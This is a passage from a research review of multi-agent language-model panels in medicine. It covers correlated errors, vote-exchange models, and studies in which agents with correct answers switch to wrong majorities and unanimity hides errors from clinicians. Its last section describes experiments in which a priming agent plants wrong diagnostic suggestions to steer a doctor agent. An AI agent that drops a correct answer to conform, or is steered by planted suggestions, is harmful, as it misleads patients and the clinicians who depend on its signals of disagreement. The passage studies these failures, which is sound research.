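Using different models should weaken these links, but perhaps by less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after the analysis controlled for shared company. A panel of the best available models may therefore be less diverse than it appears, even if the models come from different companies.

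Some of this overlap comes from the questions, because exam writers choose wrong options that look attractive. Whatever its source, the overlap concentrates a panel's wrong votes on one option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

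Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned such correlations into a count of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of models and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, when independent voters of the same accuracy would have reached 99.99%. Kohli's answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people on sentences that people often read differently, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings. The same formula applied to the shared-draw example, where the correlation is 0.6, makes three agents worth about 1.4.

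There is also some medical evidence, though less. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) gives the example of a question, from a medical question set, about the direction in which nerve fibres transport material. A group of strong models, mostly from the GPT family, got it wrong because the GPT models shared an error, while a mixed group with lower average accuracy got it right. The paper also proves that if models are equally accurate and equally correlated, adding more of them cannot reduce the error rate below a fixed minimum above zero, even when their answers are combined in the best possible way. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), a vote among three models from different companies scored 86.5% on clinical questions, while the best of the three scored 86.9% alone.

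### What an exchange does on average

Choi and colleagues modelled what happens when agents vote, read one another's answers and then try again. In their model, an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each option. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random, so an urn with seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one produces the right answer 70% of the time. After each round, the agent adds a ball of the matching colour for each answer it has received, including its own.

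With three such agents, the expected number of right answers in the first round is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. The expected share of right balls afterwards is

$$\frac{7 + 2.1}{10 + 3} = 0.7$$

which is where it started. A single discussion can still move the belief. If all three agents happen to be right, the share rises to 10/13, or 77%, and if all three are wrong it drops to 7/13, or 54%. But the rises and falls cancel out on average. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. If the agents start at 40%, they stay at 40% on average, so in this model an exchange neither repairs a shared error nor makes it more common.

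The exchange makes the agents less independent because they have all added the same balls to their urns. In this example, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time on the first answers and 78.0% after one round of exchange. If the urns start with a tenth as many balls, colleagues' answers sway the agents more, and the vote after one round is right only 74.5% of the time.

The result assumes that the agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a right answer influences them no more than a wrong one. It also assumes that they start with identical beliefs and that every agent receives every answer. Choi and colleagues show that the result can fail for an individual agent when the agents form a line or a ring and read only their neighbours' answers. When agents with different beliefs all read one another's answers, individual beliefs can drift, but a pooled measure of the group's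 belief stays the same on average.

Their experiments used small models and seven sets of questions. The agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. Hao and colleagues' 107 repaired majorities and 107 spoiled ones fit the same pattern. On professional medicine questions, with up to five agents, the scores were mixed:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B with personas |
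|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 78.7% | 74.4% | 78.9% |
| Majority of the first answers | 79.4% | 82.0% | 82.4% |
| Two rounds, with every agent reading the others | 80.5% | 78.7% | 84.2% |
| Two rounds through a central agent | 81.6% | 69.5% | 80.5% |

The third column is the best case for simulated specialists, since personas such as a doctor and a psychologist gained about two points by exchanging answers. The central agent is a synthesiser that writes the updated response in every round. With Llama, it scored below a single agent and had fallen to 58.5% after five rounds. A neutral exchange of votes would not cause such a fall, so the merging step probably introduced errors.

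### Shared misconceptions

In the urn model, two wrong colleagues add two balls to an agent's urn. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, allow them much more influence. Their analysis assumes that a model first infers an underlying idea, or concept, from its prompt and then writes a reply that expresses it. For the cat bite, one concept might be "bacteria from a cat's mouth" and another "MRSA". With $\theta$ for the concept, the chance of a particular reply in the next round is proportional to

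$$\sum_\theta P(\text{reply} \mid \theta)\, P(\text{case} \mid \theta)\, P(\theta) \prod_j P(\text{reply}_j \mid \theta)$$

The product at the end contains one factor for each reply from the previous round. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent reading the case alone favours cat-bite bacteria over MRSA by four to one, and each colleague's argument for MRSA triples the odds of MRSA. After one such argument, cat-bite bacteria still lead by four to three. After two, MRSA leads by nine to four, although nobody has learned anything new about the girl.

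Multiplying the factors would be sound if each colleague had examined the patient separately. But when copies of one model have read the same text, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the first copy's answer.

Estornell and Liu derive three consequences. The chance that another round changes the leading concept approaches zero as the number of identical agents grows. As the number of similar replies grows, they outweigh the case itself in determining the agents' next answers. Expected accuracy at the end of the debate falls as more agents share a misconception, meaning that they usually treat a wrong concept as a better explanation of such cases than the true one. The first two results concern very large numbers of agents or replies, so for a panel of three or five they indicate the direction of the effect but not its size.

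The two analyses differ on whether discussion strengthens a majority. Choi and colleagues' agents answer in proportion to their beliefs, so an agent that is 60% confident in an answer gives it 60% of the time, and a small lead tends to stay small. In Estornell and Liu's model, the effects of repeated arguments compound, so a small lead can become overwhelming. Real language models may do either, depending on how readily they conform. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicts that the change between the two is sudden and that a collective bias appears once conformity passes a threshold, which depends on the models' initial bias and the randomness of their answers.

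### What a summary can lose

A synthesiser that receives only the specialists' analyses cannot add information about the case beyond what those analyses contain. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory that processing a message cannot add information about the thing it describes. A report can make the analyses easier to use, which may help a model that handles long prompts badly, but it cannot restore a symptom that every specialist left out.

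The coordinator's report can easily leave out information, though. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu et al., 2026) tested a shortened version of MedAgents in which a coordinator writes a report of three to five sentences. The coordinator receives each agent's answer but only the first 500 characters of its analysis. If a specialist lists the findings first and gives the decisive argument after that cutoff, the coordinator receives the answer without the argument. The agents communicate only through the report, so the other specialists never see what it omits.

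Even in a complete summary, "two specialists suspect MRSA" could mean that they noticed two different signs of it or that both made the same guess, and the two cases should carry different weight.

A report also gives every agent the same new influence. The jury literature has a model for this, in which voters sometimes copy an opinion leader. Suppose the report is wrong and each agent adopts its answer with probability $r$, otherwise keeping its own vote, which is right with probability $p$. The agent is then right with probability $(1-r)p$. A large panel can outvote the report only if this is above one half, which requires

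$$r < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

For agents that are right 70% of the time, the limit is about 29%. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on two exams, agents that alone had the right answer switched to the majority's wrong one in 59–72% of cases. These tests cover a narrower situation than the formula does, but the rates are far above the limit.

A synthesiser that rereads the case may notice what the specialists missed. But if it runs on the same model, its reading is roughly one more draw from the same source and tends to go wrong on the same trap questions. Even a separate model may not help, as He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Minority Sentinel*. They had three models from different companies debate, then asked a language-model judge to read the debates and decide when to overrule a two-to-one majority. The minority was right in 25.5% of these splits, but the judge overturned more correct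 majorities than wrong ones. *Minority Sentinel* attributes this to blind spots that the judge shares with the debaters. The judge may also have been too willing to overrule majorities that were usually right.

A synthesiser can also contribute knowledge that the panel lacked, such as a test result or a relevant document. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), an instruction to play devil's advocate overturned none of 746 consensus answers, whereas documents retrieved as counter-evidence overturned wrong answers more often than right ones. In the clinical comparison of three models, supplied evidence raised the score of their vote from 86.5% to 95.5% in one condition, while documents from an ordinary search left it at 86.0%. The content of the added text evidently matters more than the extra length.

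### When an exchange can help

Proponents of discussion can reply that these models leave out its main purpose, which is to let a good argument win. A person who would never find a proof may still be able to check one. If agents can likewise recognise a right argument more easily than they can find it, then right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones, and Choi and colleagues' assumption that both are equally persuasive fails. They tested an extreme version of this, in which any agent that had once given the right answer kept it. This required the answer key, so the method has no practical use, but it raised the Qwen panel's medicine score after two rounds from 80.5% to 89.0%.

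Estornell and Liu cite earlier evidence that language models are often better at judging answers than at producing them. In their experiments, debate among six copies of GPT-3.5 raised accuracy from 53% to 88% on arithmetic, but only from 73% to 74% on high-school questions in many subjects. Arithmetic is easy to check line by line, so the larger gain there is consistent with that evidence. However, they did not compare debate with a vote on the first answers, which might have produced much of the same gain. Choi and colleagues tested Qwen agents on a different set of arithmetic problems. One agent scored 81%, while five agents scored 99% by voting and 76% after two rounds of debate.

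Human specialists have a further reason to talk, because each may have examined the patient differently or know something the others do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes deliberation as sharing sources, and says a group whose members already know and think the same things has little to gain from it. Agents given the same case text have no private findings to share, but they can still exchange ideas that only one of them produced.

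To benefit from exchanging arguments, a model must change its answer because of the argument, not because of the number of agents behind it. Suppose that, whatever the size of the majority, wrong agents switch to the right answer half the time and right agents switch to the wrong one a tenth of the time. After the exchange, a panel of three that started with one right agent has 1 + 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.9 on average, and a panel that started with two has 2 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 = 2.3, so both improve. Now suppose that agents tend to follow the majority, so a lone dissenter switches 60% of the time and each member of the majority 10% of the time. The panel with two right agents rises to an average of 2.4, but the panel with one falls to 0.6. If majorities are usually right, this still raises the agents' average accuracy, but it does little for the panel's final answer because most of the new right votes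 join majorities that would have won anyway.

A researcher could test a model for this ability by choosing questions it usually gets wrong and showing it one argument for the right answer and one for its most common wrong answer, without saying how many agents support each. If the model picks the right answer much more often than it does alone, and rarely abandons right answers in the reverse test, an exchange between agents should help. Training could encourage the same behaviour by rewarding a model for accepting good corrections and resisting bad ones.

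How easily a model recognises a correct medical argument depends on what it has learned. Three agents on the infant's panel objected to the advice about fruit juice, and the synthesiser could act on their objections because the model has learned what a four-week-old drinks. The argument against vancomycin is harder to recognise as correct because it depends on the fact that vancomycin does not treat *Pasteurella*. If the model learned that fact but failed to use it, a reminder from another agent may be enough. If it never learned the fact, no copy on the panel will be able to tell the correct argument from the mistaken one.

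## Votes recorded before and after the synthesised report

The professor in the cat-bite case gave up the right drug after one exchange, but a single trace can't show how often that happens. To measure this, Nguyen and colleagues ran thousands of exam questions through a small panel and recorded each agent's vote before and after it read the synthesiser's report.

Nguyen and colleagues were mainly concerned with deferral, which means handing a question to a clinician instead of answering it. A hospital might let the system answer when its agents agree and call in a doctor when they don't. That only makes sense if the agents disagree more often on the questions the panel gets wrong. The researchers wanted to know whether this is still true after the agents read a summary of one another's views.

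### Nine calls per question

The program is a one-round version of MedAgents and makes nine calls to the model:

1. One call names three specialist roles that suit the question.
2. Three calls, one for each role, analyse the question and its options separately. Each analysis ends with a first vote.
3. One call, the synthesiser, writes a report of three to five sentences on where the analyses agree and disagree.
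4. Three calls give each specialist the question, the report and the opening of its own analysis, and ask whether it will "maintain or update" its answer. This produces the second votes.
5. One call, in the role of a senior physician, receives the three revised positions and returns a letter.

Each specialist here gets the full question again before its second vote, unlike a voter in the original MedAgents. However, its own first answer may be missing, because the program passes on only the first 500 characters of each analysis and the analysis prompt asks for the answer at the end. Many agents therefore had to decide whether to keep an answer that their prompt probably no longer contained. This could make them switch more readily, but one of the variants described below removes the problem.

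The experiment used Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, three models with freely downloadable weights. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. In the main runs, all the agents on a panel used the same model. The panels answered four-option questions, 1,272 from the development set of MedQA and 2,000 from VM14K, a Vietnamese collection that covers 34 specialties. Each panel answered the MedQA questions three times and the Vietnamese ones twice, with a different random seed each time, and the results are averages over those runs.

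### More agreement and almost the same score

With Qwen3-32B on MedQA, the first votes were unanimous on 81.2% of the questions, and the unanimous answer was right 89.9% of the time. The second votes were unanimous on 96.8% of the questions, but only 84.5% of those answers were right. The panel was unanimous and wrong on 8.2% of all questions in the first vote and 15.0% in the second. In an average run, unanimous answers increased by about 198, from 1,033 to 1,231, and unanimous wrong answers increased by about 87.

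Answers hardly changed on questions where the panel was unanimous from the start, and the final answer was right on 89.8% of them. Among questions where the panel disagreed at first and then came together, the final answer was right on only 59.1% of those that began with a two-to-one split and 39.5% of those that began with three different answers. The second votes alone don't show this difference, because they are unanimous in all three groups.

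A majority vote on the first answers would have scored 84.1%, close to the final answer's 83.3%. The scores are close because an agent can change its vote without changing the panel's answer. If two agents choose B and one chooses C, for example, the panel answers B whether or not the third agent switches to B. The score can change only when the majority changes or the last model call overrules it. That call rarely overruled the majority, returning the most common answer in the second vote on 90–99% of questions, depending on the model and the question set.

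The majority answer sometimes changed, and for Qwen3-32B on MedQA these changes slightly lowered accuracy. About 220 questions per run began with a two-to-one split. The first majority was right on 60.5% of them and the final answer on 57.1%. Since these questions made up about a sixth of the exam, overall accuracy fell by roughly 0.6 points. In the other five combinations of model and question set, the final answer on split questions scored within 1.6 points of the first majority, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

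The panel made nearly as many mistakes as a simple vote would have, but most of the disagreement that had pointed to those mistakes was gone by the second vote. The first votes were split on about half of the questions the panel got wrong, and the second votes were split on only about a tenth.

A common measure of such a warning sign is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick at random one question that the panel got wrong and one that it got right. The AUROC is the chance, in percent, that the agents agreed less on the wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A useless sign scores 50 and a perfect one scores 100. If every vote is simply either split or unanimous, this comes to

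$$\text{AUROC} = 50 \times (1 + s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{right}})$$

where $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the share of wrong answers that come with a split vote and $s_{\text{right}}$ is the same share for right answers. For the first votes, the shares are about 0.50 and 0.12, which gives 69. For the second votes, they are about 0.10 and 0.02, which gives 54. The published figures, which also distinguish two-to-one splits from three-way ones, are 69.2 and 54.3.

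Suppose clinicians take over the fifth of the questions on which the agents agree least. If those questions are chosen by the first votes, before the report, the system gets 10.2% of the rest wrong. If they are chosen by the second votes, after the report, it gets 15.5% wrong, not much better than the 16.7% without clinicians. In the second votes the agents agree fully on 96.8% of the questions, so most of the fifth has to be picked at random from those.

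The other panels showed the same pattern. Each cell gives the number for the first votes, then the number for the second votes.

| Model and questions | Unanimous | Unanimous answer right | Unanimous and wrong, of all questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.2% → 96.8% | 89.9% → 84.5% | 8.2% → 15.0% | 69.2 → 54.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MedQA | 90.3% → 96.1% | 94.0% → 92.0% | 5.4% → 7.7% | 67.8 → 57.3 |
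| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 55.8% → 83.7% | 79.9% → 70.9% | 11.2% → 24.3% | 66.9 → 57.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, Vietnamese | 72.3% → 94.9% | 79.8% → 72.7% | 14.6% → 25.9% | 65.4 → 53.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Vietnamese | 79.4% → 90.8% | 76.0% → 71.7% | 19.1% → 25.7% | 62.5 → 55.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Vietnamese | 40.6% → 65.1% | 64.3% → 53.7% | 14.5% → 30.1% | 62.1 → 56.1 |

*Unanimously Wrong* found a similar gap in another medical system, 67.7 for first-round agreement and 51.2 for final agreement, partly because that system stops as soon as its agents agree. Asking the agents how confident they are may not compensate for this, since in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) debate also shrank the difference in stated confidence between right and wrong answers.

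### Lone dissenters switch whether they are right or wrong

When a panel split two to one, a dissenter with the right answer switched to the majority's wrong one in 59–72% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. A dissenter with a wrong answer joined the majority in 63–78% of cases. For Qwen3-32B on MedQA, an average run had 220 dissenters. About 61 were right, of whom about 44 switched, and about 159 were wrong, of whom about 121 switched.

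If the agents had been judging arguments on their merits, dissenters who were right should have kept their votes far more often than those who were wrong. The difference was largest for Llama-3.1-8B on MedQA, where 59% of the right dissenters and 78% of the wrong ones switched. In every other case, the difference was between three and seven percentage points.

When exactly one first vote was right, the final answer was right 22–35% of the time. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) argues that discussion can correct a wrong majority if the members who are right voice their dissent. In Nguyen and colleagues' main program, a dissenter's chance of changing the outcome depends on whether the synthesiser's report includes the dissenter's argument as well as its answer.

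Some of this switching may have little to do with the other agents, and so may not be conformity. Three copies of one model draw their answers from much the same distribution. A lone dissenter has often drawn one of the less common answers, and if it tried again, it would tend to give the more common one, which the other two already hold. Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o agents changed 37% of their answers to disputed questions when they reconsidered alone. Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that voted again without reading anything from the others, so their data can't separate this effect from conformity.

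Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, ran that comparison outside medicine. Seven models from different companies judged whether code samples were correct. After one round in which each judge read the others' verdicts and reasons, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one point. On a closely matched set of samples, the rise was 79.6% as large when judges took a second look without seeing any other verdict, and 91.5% as large when they saw the verdicts but no reasons. These figures cover fewer than half of the 600 samples because Shu dropped any sample for which a judge's reply lacked a readable verdict. The judges had disagreed more on the dropped samples.

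If medical panels behave the same way, much of the new agreement comes from asking the agents twice, and hiding the other agents' votes would not prevent it. Either way, the effect on deferral is much the same, because the votes converge without becoming more accurate. In Shu's panel, at least one agent dissented on about two thirds of the errors before the debate, but after three rounds every wrong decision was unanimous.

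### A simulation of the switching

Nguyen and colleagues used a simulation to test whether a panel that ends up unanimous on nearly every question must lose its warning sign, since so little disagreement remains. They kept the recorded first votes and replaced the second votes on the two-to-one questions, 200 times for each run, under three rules for the lone dissenter. The panel's answer was the most common second vote.

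| Second votes | AUROC, Qwen3-32B on MedQA | AUROC, all six combinations |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 54.3 | 53.6–57.3 |
| Simulated: right and wrong dissenters switch at their observed rates | 55.4 | 55.0–58.0 |
| Simulated: all dissenters switch at one common rate | 55.0 | 54.4–56.9 |
| Simulated: only wrong dissenters switch | 66.1 | 61.0–68.1 |

With the observed rates, the simulation came within 1.6 points of the recorded AUROC in every combination, so the dissenters' behaviour accounts for nearly all of the loss. The other two rules were set up to produce about the same amount of agreement. For Qwen3-32B on MedQA, the panel became unanimous on 94.7% of questions with one common rate and on 94.2% when only wrong dissenters switched. The AUROC was 55 with the common rate, but 66 when only wrong dissenters switched, which is close to its value before the exchange. A panel can therefore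 converge almost completely and still give a useful warning, if the agents that switch are the ones that were wrong.

If right and wrong dissenters on the 220 split questions switch at the same rate, about 55 dissenters keep their answers. The majority is wrong on about 22 of those 55 questions, so the remaining splits flag about 22 of the panel's roughly 200 wrong answers. If only wrong dissenters switch, all 61 right ones keep their answers. Each of them disagrees with a wrong majority, so the remaining splits flag 61 wrong answers and almost no right ones.

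No real panel could follow this last rule, because it requires the answer key. The rule would not improve the score, since two wrong agents still outvote a right one, but a clinician who reviewed the split votes would find more of the mistakes. The simulation does not show why the agents switch. It shows that switching without regard to correctness is enough to cause the loss, whether the agents switch because of pressure from the majority or an ordinary second draw.

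A mathematical argument supports the same conclusion. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves that a judge who receives only the points the debaters agree on can do no better than one who receives everything, and does worse if the disagreements carry information about the right answer. In the simulation, that information comes from the difference between dissenters who hold out because they are right and those who hold out by chance.

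### Three different models, and no report

The shared model and the shared summary are the obvious possible causes, so Nguyen and colleagues removed each in turn, using the Vietnamese questions. In one variant, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B each played one specialist, while Qwen3-32B still wrote the report and made the final decision. In the other, three copies of Qwen3-32B read one another's full analyses, labelled with each role and answer, and the program wrote no report.

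| | Three copies, with report | Three models, with report | Three copies, full analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 72.3% → 94.9% | 39.6% → 78.9% | 72.5% → 92.7% |
| Unanimous answer right | 79.8% → 72.7% | 86.3% → 73.5% | 79.2% → 74.3% |
| Unanimous and wrong, of all questions | 14.6% → 25.9% | 5.4% → 20.9% | 15.1% → 23.8% |
| AUROC | 65.4 → 53.6 | 68.1 → 57.4 | 63.3 → 55.3 |

Before the exchange, members of the mixed panel agreed less often than the three copies did, but were right more often when they agreed, much as the theory of independent votes would suggest. One exchange removed most of that advantage, leaving the mixed panel's unanimous answers barely more reliable than those of the three copies.

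Most of the new agreement came from the weakest member, Llama-3.1-8B. Following the others raised the accuracy of its votes from 47.5% to 63.1%, while the accuracy of the two larger models' votes changed by less than one percentage point. The panel as a whole gained little. Its final answers scored 69.7%, only 0.9 points more than Qwen3-32B's first votes alone, and the small model's vote was largely no longer independent. A designer who mixes models to get independent views would have to collect the votes before the models read one another's work.

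The variant without a report bears on whether the summary is to blame. It also restores everything that the 500-character limit had cut off, including each agent's own first answer. A dissenter with the right answer still switched in about two thirds of cases, and the simulation gave the same result as before, with an AUROC of 54.2 when all dissenters switched at one rate and 63.8 when only wrong ones did. The loss therefore needs neither a summary nor shortened analyses. The summary may make it slightly worse, since the panel was unanimous and wrong on 25.9% of questions with the report and on 23.8% without it. Leaving out the report also raised the cost, from about 4,700 tokens per question to about 7,400. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

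This result doesn't show that synthesisers are free of the faults in the published traces, such as the added advice about fruit juice. The variant measures how votes change, and a report can misstate a case without changing any votes. Both versions also showed the agents their colleagues' answers, either through the synthesiser's summary of who agreed with whom or through the labels on the full analyses. Shu's judges converged nearly as much when they saw bare verdicts as when they saw verdicts with reasons, so the visible answers may matter more than the form of the text around them. A version that passed on the clinical arguments but hid the answers would help to separate the two effects.

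### Why one study finds 5% and another 65–78%

When exactly one first vote was right, Nguyen and colleagues' panels still gave a wrong final answer in 65–78% of cases. In Zhu and colleagues' audit, panels suppressed a correct minority view in 5.11% of cases. The figures don't conflict because they have different denominators. The audit's figure is 514 out of all 10,056 cases in which the auditor, a language model that read the panels' logs, checked for this failure. These include cases where the majority was right and cases where no agent was. Nguyen and colleagues divided only by the questions on which a single agent had the right answer.

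The published figures make it possible to put both on the same footing. With Qwen3-32B on MedQA, at least one first vote was right on 89.6% of the questions. All three were right on about 73.0%, and exactly two on about 10.5%. That leaves about 6.1% with exactly one right vote. The final answer was wrong on 78.0% of these, so the share of all questions is

$$0.061 \times 0.780 \approx 0.048$$

or nearly 5%. The same calculation gives about 2.6% for Llama-3.3-70B and 11% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the audit, the figure for MedQA alone was 2.88%.

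The auditor found a suppressed minority in about 3.8% of checks at the first synthesis and decision steps, and in 17–19% of checks in the second and third rounds. The later rounds contain a larger proportion of contested cases, because a design such as MedAgents starts another round only when an agent objects.

Even on the same basis, the two studies don't count exactly the same thing. Zhu and colleagues' auditor judged whether a correct minority had appeared and lost. Medical experts rejected six of the 20 flagged cases they checked, so the true rate may be lower than 5.11%. Nguyen and colleagues compared answer letters, and their count includes three-way splits, where no majority could have suppressed the right answer. The share of all cases is the useful number for a hospital that wants to know how often this kind of error will occur. The conditional rate measures how often the panel loses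 a right answer that only one agent holds.

### Keeping the first votes

The easiest remedy is to save the first votes, which the program already produces, and use them to decide which questions go to a clinician. Even when the second votes were unanimous, the first votes still helped distinguish wrong answers from right ones, with an AUROC of 67.3 for Qwen3-32B on MedQA. Recording only whether any agent changed its vote worked almost as well, with an AUROC of 64–67 for the three models on that exam.

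A system can also stop early. If all three first votes agree, it returns that answer after four calls, one to choose the roles and three for the analyses. Otherwise it makes the remaining five. With $u$ for the share of questions on which the first votes are unanimous, the average number of calls is

$$4 + 5(1-u)$$

For Qwen3-32B on MedQA, the average is 4 + 5 × 0.188, or about 4.9 calls instead of nine. Across the six combinations, the average ranged from 4.5 to 7.0 calls, and accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the full program's.

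A third option reserves the panel for doubtful questions. The system first uses self-consistency, which means asking one model the same question several times independently and taking the most common answer. If at least four of five answers agree, the system returns that answer. Otherwise, it convenes the panel. With Qwen3-32B on MedQA, this sent 13% of the questions to the panel and scored 85.6%, compared with 83.3% when every question went to the panel. But self-consistency alone scored 86.3%. The improvement came from using the panel less often, so it is weak evidence for using one at all. Only Llama-3.1-8B on the Vietnamese questions did clearly better with the selective panel than with self-consistency alone, by two points.

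Outside checks also work better before the debate. Shu replaced one judge's vote at a time with the result of running the code on some of its test cases. This changed the panel's decision in 8 of 2,037 substitutions before the debate, each time from wrong to right. It changed none after one round, because a single new vote can't overturn a margin of more than one.

None of these measures catches the errors that all the agents make from the start, and stopping early only returns those wrong answers sooner. With Qwen3-32B on MedQA, the first votes were unanimous and wrong on 8.2% of questions, about half of the panel's mistakes. On the Vietnamese questions, the share was between 14.5% and 19.1%.

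### How far the results reach

The main effect held up in several checks. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the two larger models on all 11,094 four-option questions in VM14K. Unanimous errors became more common in each of the 30 specialties with at least 150 questions. Mistakes in the answer key don't explain the result. When the team excluded 17 MedQA questions on which nearly all the models' answers agreed on an option other than the official one, Qwen3-32B's AUROC still fell from 71.1 to 54.7.

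The figures for the mixed panel are less certain. At first, the program that read the votes found no answer in about 17% of that panel's second replies, and the published figures rely on a later, more thorough reading. The first reading counted a missing vote as dissent, which made the panel unanimous on only 48.6% of questions, compared with 78.9% in the later reading. The AUROC fell by more than ten points under either reading.

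The program allowed only one round of exchange, and the agents worked from shortened texts except in the variant with full analyses. A longer discussion might give a correct dissenter time to make its case, or might make it more likely to give in to the majority. The agents answered exam questions with four options, and no clinician reviewed the questions.

Another limitation is that all three models are much weaker than the best systems of December 2026. Nguyen and colleagues also ran them in a compressed form and switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers. Stronger models may be less likely to give up a right answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models with at least 27 billion parameters went along with a wrong answer from all their peers in 7.1% of cases, compared with 27.8% for models with at most 4 billion. Size alone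 does not prevent switching, though, since Llama-3.3-70B dissenters with the right answer still switched about 60% of the time. They were answering questions on which copies of the same model had already disagreed, and a model is probably easier to sway when it is unsure.

Zhu and colleagues tested newer models with reasoning switched on. On text questions, the auditor found a suppressed minority in 3.8% of cases with GPT-5.2 and 1.1% with Gemini-3-Flash, compared with 7.4% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. These are shares of all audited cases, and a stronger model leaves fewer questions on which only one agent is right, so the lower rates don't show whether a lone correct agent on a stronger panel is more likely to keep its answer.

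## Experiments with planted mistakes and outnumbered agents

Recorded votes can't show whether one agent's early mistake caused the others' mistakes, because a question that misleads one agent would often have misled the others anyway. To measure the effect, researchers can insert a mistake and compare the outcome with a run that lacks it. They can also script an agent's colleagues to control everything the agent reads. Several of these experiments use medical cases, but most of the work on why an agent abandons a correct answer uses arithmetic, academic questions and general knowledge.

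### A wrong suggestion in a simulated clinic

*Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (Liu, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) simulates a clinic with five agents, all running on GPT-4.1. A doctor agent interviews a patient agent for ten turns and can order tests, and a measurement agent supplies the results. The doctor may then consult a specialist agent for up to five turns before giving a diagnosis. The fifth agent, the priming agent, writes a message advising the doctor to consider a certain type of disease, with or without a few sentences of reasons. Its prompt contains the correct diagnosis, so it can steer the doctor towards or away from that diagnosis.

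The 214 cases come from MedQA, but the doctor has to name the disease without a list of options. Without the priming agent, the doctor's leading diagnosis was right in 43.9% of cases after the first turn, 57.9% after the tenth, and 62.6% after consulting the specialist, who therefore helped in about ten cases.

Liu and colleagues inserted the suggestions at turns where the doctor's diagnosis had changed most sharply in earlier runs without suggestions. Many of these were turns 2, 3 and 11 (the first turn with the specialist). In the main test of 50 cases, the doctor got 25 right without a suggestion and 24 with a wrong one, which is no evidence of harm. Correct suggestions raised the number to 28, or 30 when they came with reasons.

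The harm appears in a smaller test of 25 cases where the diagnosis had changed sharply in both the interview and the consultation. Without a suggestion, the doctor got 60% of these right.

| Suggestion inserted during | Right type | Right type, with reasons | Wrong type | Wrong type, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview with the patient | 60% | 64% | 32% | 32% |
| Consultation with the specialist | 60% | 52% | 40% | 48% |
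| Both | 76% | 60% | 40% | 36% |

A wrong suggestion during the interview cut correct diagnoses from 15 to 8, even though a specialist consultation could still follow. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the specialist objected to the suggestion or endorsed it. They did find more disagreements between doctor and specialist after wrong suggestions, so the specialist probably objected some of the time.

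The specialist was also poorly placed to help. It receives the dialogue so far and the doctor's latest message, and in the undisturbed runs the doctor ordered no tests during consultations. A suggestion made during the interview can change which questions the doctor asks, and so what information the specialist receives. In one published excerpt, an infant has a swollen abdomen because of Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. After a message about abdominal tumours, the doctor asked about lumps and bruising and missed signs that pointed to the bowel, such as constipation, so a specialist reading the transcript would find answers to questions about tumours.

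Some suggestions had no lasting effect. The doctor ignored three messages about diabetes while it was investigating a rectal mass. In another case, it accepted the suggestion of a brain infection, then returned to the right diagnosis, a reaction to an antipsychotic drug, because the patient had been taking one for a long time. Liu and colleagues conclude that whether the doctor accepts an idea depends on timing and plausibility.

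The evidence that timing matters is weak. In a separate set of 1,061 scenarios, the priming agent always spoke between the interview and the consultation, and its wrong suggestions did not lower accuracy, which was 25.4% without them and 26.9–29.7% with them. But those scenarios were much harder for the doctor, and the messages named only a specialty. In the 25 cases, the diagnosis was already unstable. To isolate timing, someone would have to insert the same message into the same cases at different turns.

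The baseline is probably mismatched in one further comparison, which seems to show wrong suggestions raising accuracy from 19% to as much as 44%. The comparison is supposed to cover 25 cases, but 19.0% corresponds to 4 right out of 21, and the same baseline appears in another test that did have 21 cases.

### A biased doctor and an unbiased specialist

In an earlier workshop paper, *Modeling Cognitive and Implicit Biases in Multi-Agent Medical Systems for Clinical Diagnoses* (2025), Hassan, Liu and colleagues used nearly the same clinic to study biases known from human medicine. They wrote the bias into the doctor's standing instructions and left the specialist's unchanged. They tested 22 cognitive biases, such as overconfidence, and 11 prejudices about patients on 25 MedQA cases and 25 case descriptions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

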